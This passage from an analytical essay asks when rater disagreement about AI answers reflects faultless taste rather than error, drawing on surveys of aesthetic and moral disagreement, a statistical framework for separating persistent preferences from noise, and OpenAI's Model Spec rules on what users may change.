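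Whether people accept both sides also depends on the particular answer in dispute. Pecsok and Aparicio (2024), in *How can they both be right?*, showed 55 participants pictures of 50 circles and played them recordings of two speakers disagreeing about whether "many" of the circles were blue. In other trials the colour was yellow, or the word was "few". Participants could say that only the first speaker was right, only the second was, or both could be. They accepted both speakers about half the time when 40 per cent of the circles had the colour in question, but mostly chose one speaker when 20 or 80 per cent did.

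Raters might accept both sides of a dispute over whether a 412-word answer about a kettle is too long, but not if the answer were 6,000 words. Strictly, one borderline case is enough to pass the test, but nearly every vague word has borderline cases and so would pass. A developer should therefore include short, medium and very long answers, and report the results for each length instead of a single score for "length".

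### When one speaker is an expert

Hume thought that experienced judges were more likely to be right about art. To see whether ordinary people agree, Kaiser and Rudin ran another experiment in 2021, in which 84 adult speakers of American English considered disputes about wine, beer, paintings and films. In half of the disputes, both speakers were experts. In the others, an expert contradicted someone with no expertise. For example, Andy says that a wine is tasty, and a wine expert says that it isn't. The researchers had the novice speak first because it would have seemed odd for him to correct an expert.

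Each participant judged 16 of these disputes, mixed with 24 unrelated items, on a six-point scale from 1 ("One of the two people is wrong") to 6 ("Both people can be right"). Half of the adjectives were positive, such as "delicious" and "inspiring", and half were negative, such as "revolting" and "boring", but this made no clear difference to the ratings. Participants then said whether they considered experts' opinions in each field more valid than other people's, or everyone's opinions equally valid.

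Most participants thought that everyone's opinion was equally valid in all four fields. But more of them favoured experts on wine and art than on beer and films (χ² = 8.91, p < 0.003). The ratings depended partly on this attitude:

| Field | Participants who thought all opinions equal, compared with those who favoured experts | Disputes with one expert, compared with two |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | Ratings higher by an estimated 1.03 points | Ratings lower by an estimated 0.54 points among participants who favoured experts |
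| Art | Ratings higher by an estimated 1.59 points | No effect |
| Beer | Ratings higher, but not significantly | No clear effect |
| Films | Ratings higher, but not significantly | No clear effect |

Participants who respected wine experts seem to have deferred to the expert who contradicted Andy. The evidence is fairly weak, because the effect only just met the researchers' threshold for significance and most of the 84 participants did not favour experts. More surprisingly, participants who respected art experts saw about as much fault when two experts disagreed as when an expert disagreed with a novice. They can't simply have been siding with the expert, because half of the disputes were between two experts. Perhaps, like Hume, they thought that paintings have merits that even an expert can miss. Kaiser and Rudin leave explaining the difference between wine and art to later work, but suggest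 that wine may seem more objective because critics often give it scores.

A developer's choice of raters could therefore affect which settings users get. A company might recruit professional editors because they notice more about tone. If editors also think that trained writers' opinions on tone are more valid than other people's, they may be more likely to say that one side of a dispute about formality must be wrong, and fewer qualities would then pass the test. Kaiser and Rudin's study doesn't show how experts would answer, since only about 4 per cent of participants claimed expertise in any given field. The developer can at least ask raters whether they think experts' opinions are more valid, and check whether the result depends on those who do.

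### Taste, manners, morals and facts

A developer can interpret a rating for formality only by comparing it with ratings for other subjects. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, studied how people treat disagreements about facts, morals, social conventions and taste. They asked 50 Princeton students to rate their agreement with each of 26 statements and to say whether it was true, false or an opinion. For each student, they then picked five statements on which the student had a firm view and said that somebody else had disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, that the student might be mistaken, or something else.

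Goodwin and Darley combined the answers into a score from 1 to 3. A student who called a statement true and the other person mistaken scored 3. A student who called it an opinion and said that neither need be mistaken scored 1, and mixed answers scored 2. In a second experiment, 76 students said whether there could be a correct answer, instead of choosing between true, false and opinion. The average scores were:

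| Kind of statement | Example | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Boston is further north than Los Angeles | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Morals | Robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Convention | Wearing pyjamas and a bathrobe to a seminar is wrong | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton | 1.34 | 1.43 |

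This seems encouraging for the test, since taste and fact are near opposite ends of the scale. But formality is at least partly a matter of social convention. A chatty reply to a letter of condolence is more like wearing pyjamas to a seminar than like a Sinatra record, so raters may well put the reply near the middle.

The students could agree with a claim without treating it as factual. On a scale from 1 to 6, their average agreement that Sinatra was the better singer was 4.87, yet only 3 per cent called the claim true and the rest called it an opinion. This limits how far a claim's popularity can explain whether people treat it as factual. However, Beebe reports that Goodwin and Darley later found that people treat a moral statement as more objective when they think others agree with it.

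The averages also hide large differences within each category. In the first experiment, 61 per cent of students said it was true that robbing the bank would be bad, but only 2 per cent said the same of a statement about the permissibility of abortion, which 92 per cent called an opinion. Each student rated eight moral statements, and only 13 of the 50 students treated all eight as the same kind of claim. A developer who surveyed "moral content" as a single response quality would therefore get a result that depended mainly on which examples the survey used.

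Controversy can also make a fact look like an opinion. In the same experiment, 28 per cent of students called the claim that humans evolved from earlier primates an opinion. In the second experiment, 17 per cent said there could be no correct answer. Most cut-offs would still prevent users from changing what a model says about evolution, but if the people surveyed doubted evolution more, the same cut-offs might allow it. These surveys measure how people regard a dispute, and people can be wrong. Where evidence can settle a question, a developer should rely on that evidence and use surveys only for questions of tone and taste.

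The age of the raters may also matter. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) found that younger participants treated moral statements as less objective than older ones did. Among children, however, Foushee and Srinivasan found that willingness to accept both sides increased with age. Even children aged eight and nine who had watched the puppets see the same pimwits accepted both sides about "pretty" only 67 per cent of the time. Foushee and Srinivasan raise the possibility that adults have learned that calling a matter of taste subjective is the polite answer. They point out that the same adults have all disagreed with somebody about whether a film or a song was good.

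The largest of these surveys, *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019), asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to describe something they found very beautiful and to imagine meeting somebody who didn't find it beautiful at all. Only 7 per cent said that one of the two was correct and the other wasn't, though many philosophers since Hume and Kant have assumed that common sense treats the person who doesn't see the beauty as mistaken. Another 41 per cent said both were correct, and 52 per cent said neither was, because it made no sense to talk about correctness.

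Contextualists and relativists would expect people to say that both sides are correct, while simple expressivists would expect them to say that neither side is correct or incorrect. Both answers imply that nobody is at fault. But a scale from "one is wrong" to "both can be right" gives people who think that neither side is right or wrong no way to say so, and they might choose any point on it. The wording of the question may also affect the result. Results from Andow (2022) suggest that people do think judgements of beauty can be correct or incorrect, though perhaps only relative to very specific circumstances.

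Answers also varied between regions. In Europe, 4.8 per cent of participants said that only one person was correct about beauty, compared with 22 per cent in the combined sample from India and Indonesia. If a developer required 80 per cent of raters to find no fault, beauty would pass in Europe, at about 95 per cent, but narrowly fail in India and Indonesia, at 78 per cent. The 200 participants in India and Indonesia were all students, so their answers are weak evidence about either country as a whole. But a company with users around the world would have to decide whether to use one verdict for everyone.

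### An item about formality

A survey item for "this answer is too formal" might read as follows:

> A user asked an AI model for the boiling point of ethanol. The model answered: "At standard atmospheric pressure, the boiling point of ethanol is approximately 78 degrees Celsius."
>
> Two people read this answer. Each is deciding how the model should write to them in future. One says, "This answer is too formal." The other says, "No, it is not too formal."
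>
> Which of these best describes their disagreement?
>
> - One of them is wrong.
> - Both of them can be right.
> - Neither is right or wrong, because there is no correct answer.
> - I can't tell.
>
> Please give your reason in one sentence.

The boiling point is correct, so nobody can fault the person who defends the answer for defending a factual error. The item doesn't mention either person's job or reading habits, which the developer can add in other versions. Asking for a reason is useful because people defend different kinds of judgement in different ways. When Foushee and Srinivasan asked students to explain their verdicts, the students tended to point to the object for "spotted", to what the puppets had seen for "tall" and to the puppets' opinions for "pretty". If a rater says that one of the two people is wrong because "most people would find this stiff", she is probably judging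 how popular the answer would be.

After the disputes, the developer can ask how many people out of 100 would call the answer too formal, and whether trained writers' opinions on tone are more valid than other people's. It should get its ordinary preference ratings from different people, because judging disputes can change a rater's own views. Pecsok and Aparicio asked their participants about "many" and "few" before and after they heard the disagreements. Afterwards, participants were more willing to say that "many" of the circles were blue or yellow when half of them were, and less willing to say "few" at 60 per cent. Both shifts were in the direction they already favoured. Another 58 people, who heard the same claims as separate statements, showed no such change.

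The survey should also include disputes whose status is clear, such as one over the boiling point and one over whether a pun is funny. Suppose 100 raters judge these two disputes and the one over formality. Six say that both sides can be right about the boiling point or that there is no correct answer, 68 say this about formality, and 91 say it about the pun. Formality is then (68 − 6) / (91 − 6), or about 73 per cent, of the way from the boiling point to the pun. It passes if the developer requires a simple majority of raters, but not if the threshold is 80.

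The survey doesn't show which cut-off is right. A developer might choose one by comparing the harm of withholding a harmless setting with the harm of letting users change something that has a correct answer. This would be sensible, and it would favour a low cut-off for formality, because an overly chatty model does little harm. But the developer would then be deciding partly by the setting's consequences, not just by whether anyone in the dispute is mistaken.

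An average would make the choice harder to see. On Kaiser and Rudin's six-point scale, a mean of 4.4 could come from 60 raters choosing 4 and 40 choosing 5, who all lean slightly towards saying both can be right. It could also come from 68 raters choosing 6 and 32 choosing 1, who flatly disagree about whether formality is a matter of taste. In the second case, the developer should read the reasons the 32 gave before deciding that they have found a mistake.

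## Telling taste from error in rater data

Developers usually don't have survey responses like these, only records of which of two answers each rater preferred. If a rater picks the short version of the kettle instructions over the long one, the record doesn't show why, or whether she thinks somebody who picked the long one would be wrong. She may like brevity, have spotted a false claim in the long version, or have had no preference and picked one because she had to.

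To apply the test, the developer has to find out whether the raters really have different preferences, and then whether any of those preferences rests on a mistake. The developer can answer the first question by collecting the raters' choices differently, but needs evidence from outside those choices to answer the second.

### What a forced choice hides

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what choices between pairs of answers can reveal about disagreement. In their model, a rater may prefer the first answer (+1), prefer the second (−1), or do neither (0). The zero covers ties, refusals and answers that the rater can't compare. Each rater has a stable type, which includes anything lasting that affects her choices, but she may still respond differently on different occasions. Three quantities then describe the responses to any one pair:

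- **Average preference (μ)** is the mean response, between −1 and +1.
- **Persistent disagreement (τ)** is the variance between raters' own average responses. It is 0 if every rater has the same average, and 1 if half of them always prefer one answer and half always prefer the other.
- **Non-binary responses (α)** are the share of responses that are zero.

Developers often make raters choose one answer and don't keep track of which choices came from the same person. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater with no preference then chooses as if by tossing a fair coin. The share of raters who choose the first answer is therefore (1 + μ)/2, from which the developer can calculate μ. But τ and α could have any values that satisfy two conditions:

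α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Suppose that 70 of 100 raters choose the short kettle answer and 30 choose the long one, so that μ is 0.4. This could mean that 70 people like short answers and 30 like long ones. It could also mean that 40 people like the short answer and the other 60 don't care and choose by coin toss, so that about 30 of them pick each answer. In the second case nobody wants the long answer, so a length setting added for the 30 who chose it would help none of them.

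Collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help, because both situations produce the same data. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any method that uses only these data to tell two such situations apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

Real ratings may be harder to interpret than this, because raters with no preference don't always choose at random. If 30 raters prefer the short answer, 30 prefer the long one, and the 40 who don't care all pick whichever comes first, the first answer again wins by 70 to 30. The developer would then be wrong even about the average preference, which is zero. Varying the order of the answers guards against this habit, but not against a habit of picking the longer answer.

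### Asking the same rater twice

A developer can measure persistent disagreement by giving some raters the same pair again. Write each forced choice as +1 or −1. Two choices differ when their product is −1, so the chance that they differ is:

Pr(differ) = (1 − average product) / 2

For two different raters, the choices are independent, and the average product is μ². For one rater who chooses twice, it is higher if she has a settled preference. A rater whose own average is m has an average product of m², and by the definition of variance, the mean of m² across all raters is μ² + τ. The two rates of disagreement are therefore:

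- between two raters: (1 − μ²) / 2
- within one rater: (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

Subtracting the rate at which raters contradict themselves from the rate at which they contradict each other gives τ/2, so the persistent disagreement, τ, is twice that difference.

Take two questions on which raters split 50 to 50, so that μ is 0 and two raters differ 50 per cent of the time. On the first, τ is 0.8, so a rater contradicts himself only (1 − 0.8)/2 = 10 per cent of the time. This would happen if the raters formed two equal camps, one choosing the short answer on about 95 per cent of occasions and the other on about 5 per cent. On the second, τ is 0, and each rater contradicts himself 50 per cent of the time because everybody wavers or has no preference.

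The calculation assumes that, given a rater's stable type, her second choice is independent of her first. If she remembers her first choice and repeats it to seem consistent, wavering will look like a settled preference. A delay between the two choices reduces this problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of cases. When they had first called an answer only "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (59 per cent).

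These figures suggest that many preferences are weak. Participants could say that two answers were about the same, so some of the mismatches may not have been reversals. If all the mismatches were reversals, and raters had split evenly on every pair, persistent disagreement would be 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36 overall. For the "slightly better" choices it would be about 0.17, and one fewer match among the 29 would have lowered it to 0.10. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices because the others were so inconsistent. Similarly, developers have little reason to save a preference as a setting if the user may not have it three days later.

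*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found inconsistency in larger datasets by comparing each rater's scores on similar prompts and counting scores at least 15 points apart as conflicting. The median rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts in the PRISM dataset, and on about a third in PluriHarms. This is weaker evidence than a true repeat, because a rater may have good reasons to treat similar prompts differently, such as wanting a brief answer about a kettle but not about a tax return.

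*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes that developers give raters some items twice and use the consistency of their answers to help judge their work and even set their pay. It compares this with checking raters against an expert. The choice matters for the test because an expert check suits the boiling point of ethanol but would wrongly penalise Ben for liking longer explanations. A consistency check wouldn't penalise Ben for his taste, but a rater who always chose the wrong boiling point of 87 degrees would also pass. Tying pay to consistency also gives raters with no preference a reason to memorise their choices.

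### Letting raters decline to choose

Repeats can't distinguish a rater who wavers from one who has no preference. In a forced choice, both contradict themselves half the time. The developer can separate them by adding an option to decline, since the share of raters who take it is α. But this option doesn't measure persistence, so the developer needs both. Four groups of raters who all split 50 to 50 show why:

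| Raters | μ | τ | α | Two raters differ | One rater contradicts herself | Decline when they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully settled camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Two mostly settled camps | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The percentages for differing and contradicting are for forced choices. If those choices are anonymous, we can see only the 50 to 50 split, which is the same in every row.

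A single button for declining to choose still combines two different responses. A rater may find two answers equally good, or she may be unable to compare a funny answer with a thorough one. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons recover the share of each response. The difference matters to a developer because someone who finds the answers equally good will be happy with either, while someone who can't compare them may want to say what she needs the answer for.

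If raters see the pair and the decline option twice, the developer can also learn whether the same people keep declining. Suppose raters decline to choose between two versions of a legal explanation a fifth of the time. If the same people decline each time, they may not understand the explanation, but if different people do, the two versions may just be close.

### When to average, personalise or ask

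Saravanan and colleagues turn the three quantities into a rule. The developer sets one threshold for α and one for τ, and then does the following:

1. If α is above its threshold, ask for more detailed feedback, or hold off deciding.
2. If α is not above its threshold but τ is, personalise, so that different users can get different answers.
3. If neither is above its threshold, denoise, which means treating the disagreement as noise and using the average preference.

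The rule puts α first as a precaution. If many raters have no preference between the answers, it is too early to decide whether the rest need separate treatment or an average will do. In the 70 to 30 example with 60 indifferent raters, a developer following the rule would ask. If the raters instead formed settled camps of 70 and 30, τ would be 0.84 and the developer would personalise.

Developers commonly take the majority's choice as the correct label without checking whether the disagreement is noise. *Diverging Preferences* found that ordinary reward models trained this way favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. Training on every rater's label, instead of only the majority's, did not solve the problem. The paper also introduced models that predict a spread of rewards, which were better at recognising divisive pairs. But recognising that a pair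 is divisive doesn't show whether the raters would divide in the same way next week.

The rule can miss a small minority with settled tastes, because τ is a variance and is small whenever the minority is small. If 5 per cent of raters always want emoji and 95 per cent never do, τ is 0.19. If only 3 per cent want them, it falls to about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.15, a developer following the rule would personalise for the first minority but not the second, although both are equally sure what they like. The developer could correct for this by dividing τ by 1 − μ², the largest value it can have for a given split, which gives 1 in both cases.

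So far, the evidence for the rule comes from mathematics and simulation. Saravanan and colleagues tested it on artificial data generated from their own assumptions, with both thresholds at 0.15. The data included cases that called for each of the three actions, all with the same average preferences. With 512 anonymous choices per question and no other information, the rule did little better than chance. With repeats alone, it could identify the cases for personalising but not the cases for asking. With a decline option alone, it could identify the cases for asking but confused the other two. It reliably identified all three only when it had both. These simulations confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they can't show that real raters satisfy those assumptions.

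The method may also need a lot of data. If τ and α are each at least 0.1 away from their thresholds, the paper's formulas guarantee the right action for one question with 95 per cent probability when the developer has about 15,300 repeated pairs of choices, 61,300 single choices and 960 responses with an option to decline. These amounts are sufficient but not necessary, and the simulations used far less data. But nobody will collect thousands of repeats on one pair of kettle answers. Averaging the gap over many pairs that differ mainly in length would be more realistic, and would give half the average persistent disagreement about length. The average could still hide pairs on which everybody agrees, such as those with a 6,000-word answer.

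Small samples also bias the simplest estimate of τ, which is too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average, where n is the number of single choices. With an even split among four raters, the number who rated each pair in MultiPref (one of the datasets in *Diverging Preferences*), the bias is 0.25, which is larger than the threshold in the simulations. A developer who skipped Saravanan and colleagues' correction could mistake a settled difference in taste for noise.

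### Two camps, one of them wrong

Suppose raters choose between two answers that differ only in the boiling point of ethanol. Half learned it from the textbook with the misprint and choose 87 degrees about 95 per cent of the time. The other half choose 78 degrees just as often. Two raters differ 50 per cent of the time, each contradicts himself 10 per cent of the time, and nobody declines to choose. These figures match those for the two mostly settled camps in the table, so a developer who followed the rule would again personalise the answer and let users choose the boiling point.

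Disagreement can persist without being faultless. Saravanan and colleagues don't equate the two, and they warn that lasting differences may come from how raters understand the task or which criteria they apply, rather than from their values. A false belief can last just as long. Repeating the question would not expose the error, because the raters who choose 87 degrees do so consistently.

Faultless disagreement need not persist either. Ana may enjoy puns when she is relaxed and find them irritating when she is busy, so she may rate the same pun differently on two occasions without making a mistake either time. The rule would treat her changes of mood as noise and average her ratings, so she would get a moderate number of puns whatever her mood. She would be better served by an instruction she could type when she wanted puns. And if everybody dislikes puns about limescale, τ is zero, but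 somebody who liked one would not be wrong.

Language models show a similar pattern when they answer the same questions repeatedly. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and also gave them moral dilemmas. The models often chose A over B and B over C, but then C over A. A single ranking with random noise could not explain this, so the researchers fitted a statistical model in which each choice comes from one of several consistent rankings.

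Models produced several rankings for facts as well as for jokes. GPT-OSS 20B had the equivalent of 2.00 rankings for jokes and 2.18 for city populations. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest city, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and contrast it with the differences of value they see in the moral dilemmas. Each model switches between its own rankings, so the rankings are not quite like camps of human raters, but they show that organised disagreement can come from error. The researchers could call it confusion only because they had census figures to compare it with.

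### Which causes are taste and which are error

A developer who can't tell from the numbers whether a disagreement is faultless can look at what the raters disagreed about. The fullest taxonomy is still the one in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). Raters preferred different answers in 39 per cent of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24 per cent of those in the HelpSteer2 dataset. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes: an underspecified task, the style of the response, refusals, and errors. They concluded that most disagreements came from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes.

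They did not ask whether each kind of disagreement was faultless. The last column below applies the test to their categories:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Taste or error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | Often neither, as raters may be judging answers to different questions |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Taste or purpose |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Taste or purpose |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
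| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Purpose, since it depends on what the reader already knows |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Unclear, as it mixes facts about harm with values |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Mostly error, since a model either can do the task or can't |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Unclear, for the same reason as safety |
| One refusal or another | 20% | 0% | Taste if only the tone differs, but error if one refusal makes a false claim |
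| Hallucinations and other errors | 14% | 24% | Error if a rater missed the fault, but weight if she noticed it and minded less |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one disagreement can have several causes. This makes them harder to use. One rater may prefer a 356-word answer about gold and silver necklaces to a 53-word one because she likes detail, while another may prefer the short one because he has spotted a mistake in the long one. Counting the pair under verbosity would hide the mistake.

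The "errors" category may also include more than mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* explains that raters may fail to notice an error or may disagree about how much it matters. Failing to notice one is a mistake, but disagreeing about its importance may be a difference of weight, as with the judges in JudgeProfile who accepted the same attributes but chose different answers. In HelpSteer2, errors played a part in nearly a quarter of the disagreements, so a developer can't treat every disagreement as taste, even if most are. Sorting the disagreements by cause also took judgement. When three of the researchers independently labelled the causes of 50 disagreements from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate after allowing for chance (κ = 0.59 and 0.58).

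Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a scale of subjectivity. At the objective end, they attribute disagreement to lapses of attention, unclear instructions, and mistakes by raters or the people running the study, and treat it as noise that the developer should remove. In more subjective tasks, they treat disagreement as signal that the developer should keep.

Under the test, the lapses and mistakes are errors, while unclear instructions are more like the underspecified tasks in the table, since two raters who understood them differently may both have judged well. Signal includes more than taste, because a rater who draws on her beliefs to label a political statement may draw on a false one. Kraus and Kroll caution that even highly subjective tasks contain some noise, so the type of task doesn't determine whether a particular disagreement reflects taste or error.

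Their scale also suggests that a developer can find disagreements that only look persistent by checking, in a small pilot study, whether clearer instructions make them disappear. If half the raters thought "better" meant "better for a beginner" and half thought it meant "better for an expert", each group might choose consistently until somebody explained the question. But instructions can also remove disagreement that the developer ought to keep. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who worked so hard to make raters agree on how violent television programmes were that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A developer who told raters that every answer over 300 words was too long would get agreement about length without learning what users want.

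### Showing raters the evidence

Asking raters for reasons would show more directly what they disagree about. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this to separate errors from reasonable variation in a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four people labelled 500 items and explained each label. In a second round, the same four saw all 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations without names, including their own, and said whether each explanation made sense. They answered "I don't know" in 158 of the 7,732 judgements. A rater who rejects her own explanation has probably found her own mistake. If she accepts somebody else's explanation for a different label, both labels may be reasonable.

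Another option is to have raters discuss their disagreements. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), which uses deliberation to reduce disagreement in group judgements, cites earlier research in which even simple reflection helped to resolve disputes. It also notes that success can depend on whether participants know how to argue and on who is grouped with whom. But a dispute that discussion resolves may still have been about taste, since Ben might give up his preference for long explanations because Ana argues well or because he wants to finish. *VariErr NLI* kept explanations anonymous partly to limit such pressure.

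A developer could adapt these methods to preference data by first asking each rater to choose an answer and give a reason. It would then show everyone the relevant facts, without revealing which answer others chose, and repeat the question a few days later. For ethanol, the facts would be an entry from a chemistry table. For the kettle, they might be the word counts, a list of the steps in each version and a note of any repetition.

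Suppose 50 of 100 raters first choose 87 degrees, but only 4 still do after seeing the table. Suppose also that 50 first choose the long kettle answer, and 45 still do after seeing the facts about both versions. The first disagreement depended on missing information, but the second apparently did not. The five who changed their minds about the kettle may have noticed the repetition, like a reader corrected by Hume's good critic, or they may have wavered. To find out which, the developer needs a second group of raters who answer twice without seeing the facts. If five of them also switch, the facts probably made no difference.

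This procedure would catch mistakes only where the developer has the right evidence to show raters. Raters may also reject good evidence, particularly on a subject such as evolution, so a disagreement that remains after they see it may still involve a mistake. The four who still choose 87 degrees are wrong, and would be even if there were 40 of them.

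## The test's verdicts beside developers' published rules

For some response qualities, a developer can apply the test without a survey or repeated ratings. Once somebody writes down the disputed claim, it is fairly clear whether both sides could be right. The verdicts below assume that users are judging answers written for themselves:

| Response quality | Disputed claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
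| Layout and emoji | "This answer has too many emoji" | Passes | Both readers can count three and still differ over whether that is too many |
| Formality | "This answer is too formal" | Passes | Readers draw the line in different places |
| Humour | "This pun is funny" | Passes | Different things make different readers laugh |
| Reading level | "This explanation is too technical" | Passes | Readers start with different knowledge and want different amounts of detail |
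| Code style | "This function needs more comments" | Passes | Programmers want different amounts of explanation beside the code |
| Code that runs | "This script runs without an error" | Fails | Anyone can run it and see |
| Arithmetic | "A 12 per cent tip on £85 is £10.20" | Fails | Anyone can check the multiplication |
| Accuracy of facts | "Ethanol boils at 87 degrees Celsius" | Fails | A chemistry table gives about 78 |
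| Accuracy of citations | "Hume published *Of the Standard of Taste* in 1757" | Fails | A library catalogue settles it |
| Warmth, agreement with the user, moral stance | "This answer is too cold" | Contested | These seem to pass, but changing them may affect accuracy or other people |
| Hedging, simplification, fiction | "This answer should mention the exceptions" | Contested | These seem to fail, at least in part, but users may have good reasons to change them |

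Code has two rows because "good code" can mean code written in a style someone likes or code that works. Ana might want fewer comments in a script that renames her holiday photographs, and nobody can show that she is wrong. She could be wrong at work, if her employer required a comment on every function. Whether the script renames the photographs is a question of fact. If it works on her laptop but not on Ben's, they may have different versions of the programming language, and they can settle any dispute about whether it works by saying which version they mean.

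The same distinction applies to citations and rounding. Under the test, a user may choose footnotes over dates in brackets, but she may not have the model cite an article that doesn't exist. She may also ask for a tip in whole pounds, as long as the model rounds £10.20 to £10 and not to £12.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave each instruction one of five levels of authority. Instructions may come from OpenAI, from the user, or from a company that builds an application on an OpenAI model. OpenAI calls such a company a developer, but "app builder" avoids confusion with the developer of the model. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. The levels also determine who can change a rule:

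| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | Don't help a user make a bomb |
| System | Only OpenAI | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| Developer | The app builder, but not the user | An airline's instruction that its chatbot should write formally |
| User | The user or the app builder, by explicit instruction | Be truthful and objective |
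| Guideline | The user or the app builder, explicitly or by implication | Avoid swearing |

The difference between the two lowest levels matters most for settings. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it may swear without being asked to, because the rule against swearing is only a guideline. A user-level rule changes only if somebody asks for the change. In March 2026, OpenAI gave tone and style as examples of guidelines, and truthfulness and objectivity as examples of user-level rules. It said the user-level rules shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes".

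OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI's reasoning is that a model should adapt its manner to each user's language, culture and preferences, and should treat the user's comments and context as evidence of those preferences. It kept some firmer standards, including objectivity. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses that the user would like it.

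In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compares the old and new versions and finds the levels of authority essentially unchanged. He objects, however, to what OpenAI counted as style: "Loving humanity is not a 'style'." The old version had whole user-level sections with instructions to love humanity and to be curious, and OpenAI has now played both down.

His objection shows that the test's verdict can depend on which claim a developer draws from a label. "The model asks too many follow-up questions" is a complaint about curiosity, and it passes the test as easily as a complaint about emoji. But "The model should care what happens to people" is a claim about how the model ought to treat everyone. Some ways of showing care are matters of taste, but that isn't enough for the claim to pass.

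### Where the rules and the test differ

For the clear cases, the test and OpenAI's rules mostly agree. Tone, depth and format pass the test, and OpenAI lets users steer them freely. Matters of truth fail it, and OpenAI protects them more strongly. Under the necessity half of the test, users may not change what a model says about the boiling point of ethanol, whereas OpenAI requires only that they ask explicitly. OpenAI says that if a user wants "a different factual stance", an explicit instruction keeps the change visible.

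A user could therefore write, "In this conversation, say that ethanol boils at 87 degrees", and the user-level rule on truthfulness would not stop the model from complying. OpenAI's rule protects the user from a change she doesn't know about. It gives less protection to a friend who receives the answer without the instruction and could then set up a distillation at the wrong temperature.

The instruction also has to be more specific than general permission to do whatever works. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the October 2026 version in which a user tells ChatGPT to use any means to get a $150 flight-change fee waived. The airline's customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, and should admit that it has failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

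In other cases, OpenAI permits less than the sufficiency half of the test would allow. Two sixteen-year-olds can disagree faultlessly about whether a violent role-playing game is fun. But under the rules for teenagers that OpenAI added in December 2025, summarised in its *Model Release Notes*, the model must refuse violent immersive role-play with either of them. OpenAI's reason is the risk of harm, which is not part of the test.

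App builders can also restrict users' choices in matters of taste. If an airline tells its chatbot to write formally, a passenger who asks for a chattier tone won't get it, because the airline's instruction overrides hers. OpenAI gives app builders this freedom because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules will lose customers to competitors. This resembles Coyne's view that a company may choose its model's tone, though Coyne relies on property rights and reputation rather than competition. Competition is a weak protection for someone who can't easily go elsewhere, such as a passenger who has already bought the ticket.

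### When a preference becomes a setting

The test determines what users may set, but not what counts as setting it. A typed instruction clearly counts, but a remark in an earlier conversation may not. OpenAI's rules are more detailed on this point, and two examples from the October 2026 version show how what counts can depend on the response quality.

In one example, which Infobae reports, a user asks for help comparing job offers. The model may take into account that she once said she wanted predictable hours, as long as it tells her so and lets her correct it. In the other, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. OpenAI wants the model to give the arguments of both supporters and critics unless the user asks for one side. The bad answer that thezvi quotes opens by saying that the court's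 conservative majority has made it "much harder for federal agencies to do their jobs".

The weight the user gives to predictable hours is part of her own decision, and she is the best judge of it. If the model infers the wrong weight, she can see the assumption and change it. The model might infer from her politics which decisions interest her, but her politics are poor evidence of what the court's decision will do. She would also struggle to notice a one-sided answer, since she would probably agree with it. The distinction between weights and facts explains OpenAI's two examples reasonably well, but it doesn't settle whether users may choose a model's moral or political stance.

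A saved setting can also conflict with what the user wants now. In OpenAI's example, a user has told ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. ChatGPT should ask whether she wants to make an exception, and order the cake if she says yes. According to Clubic, it should not ask if she orders cupcakes for her child's class, since her rule was about her own impulses.

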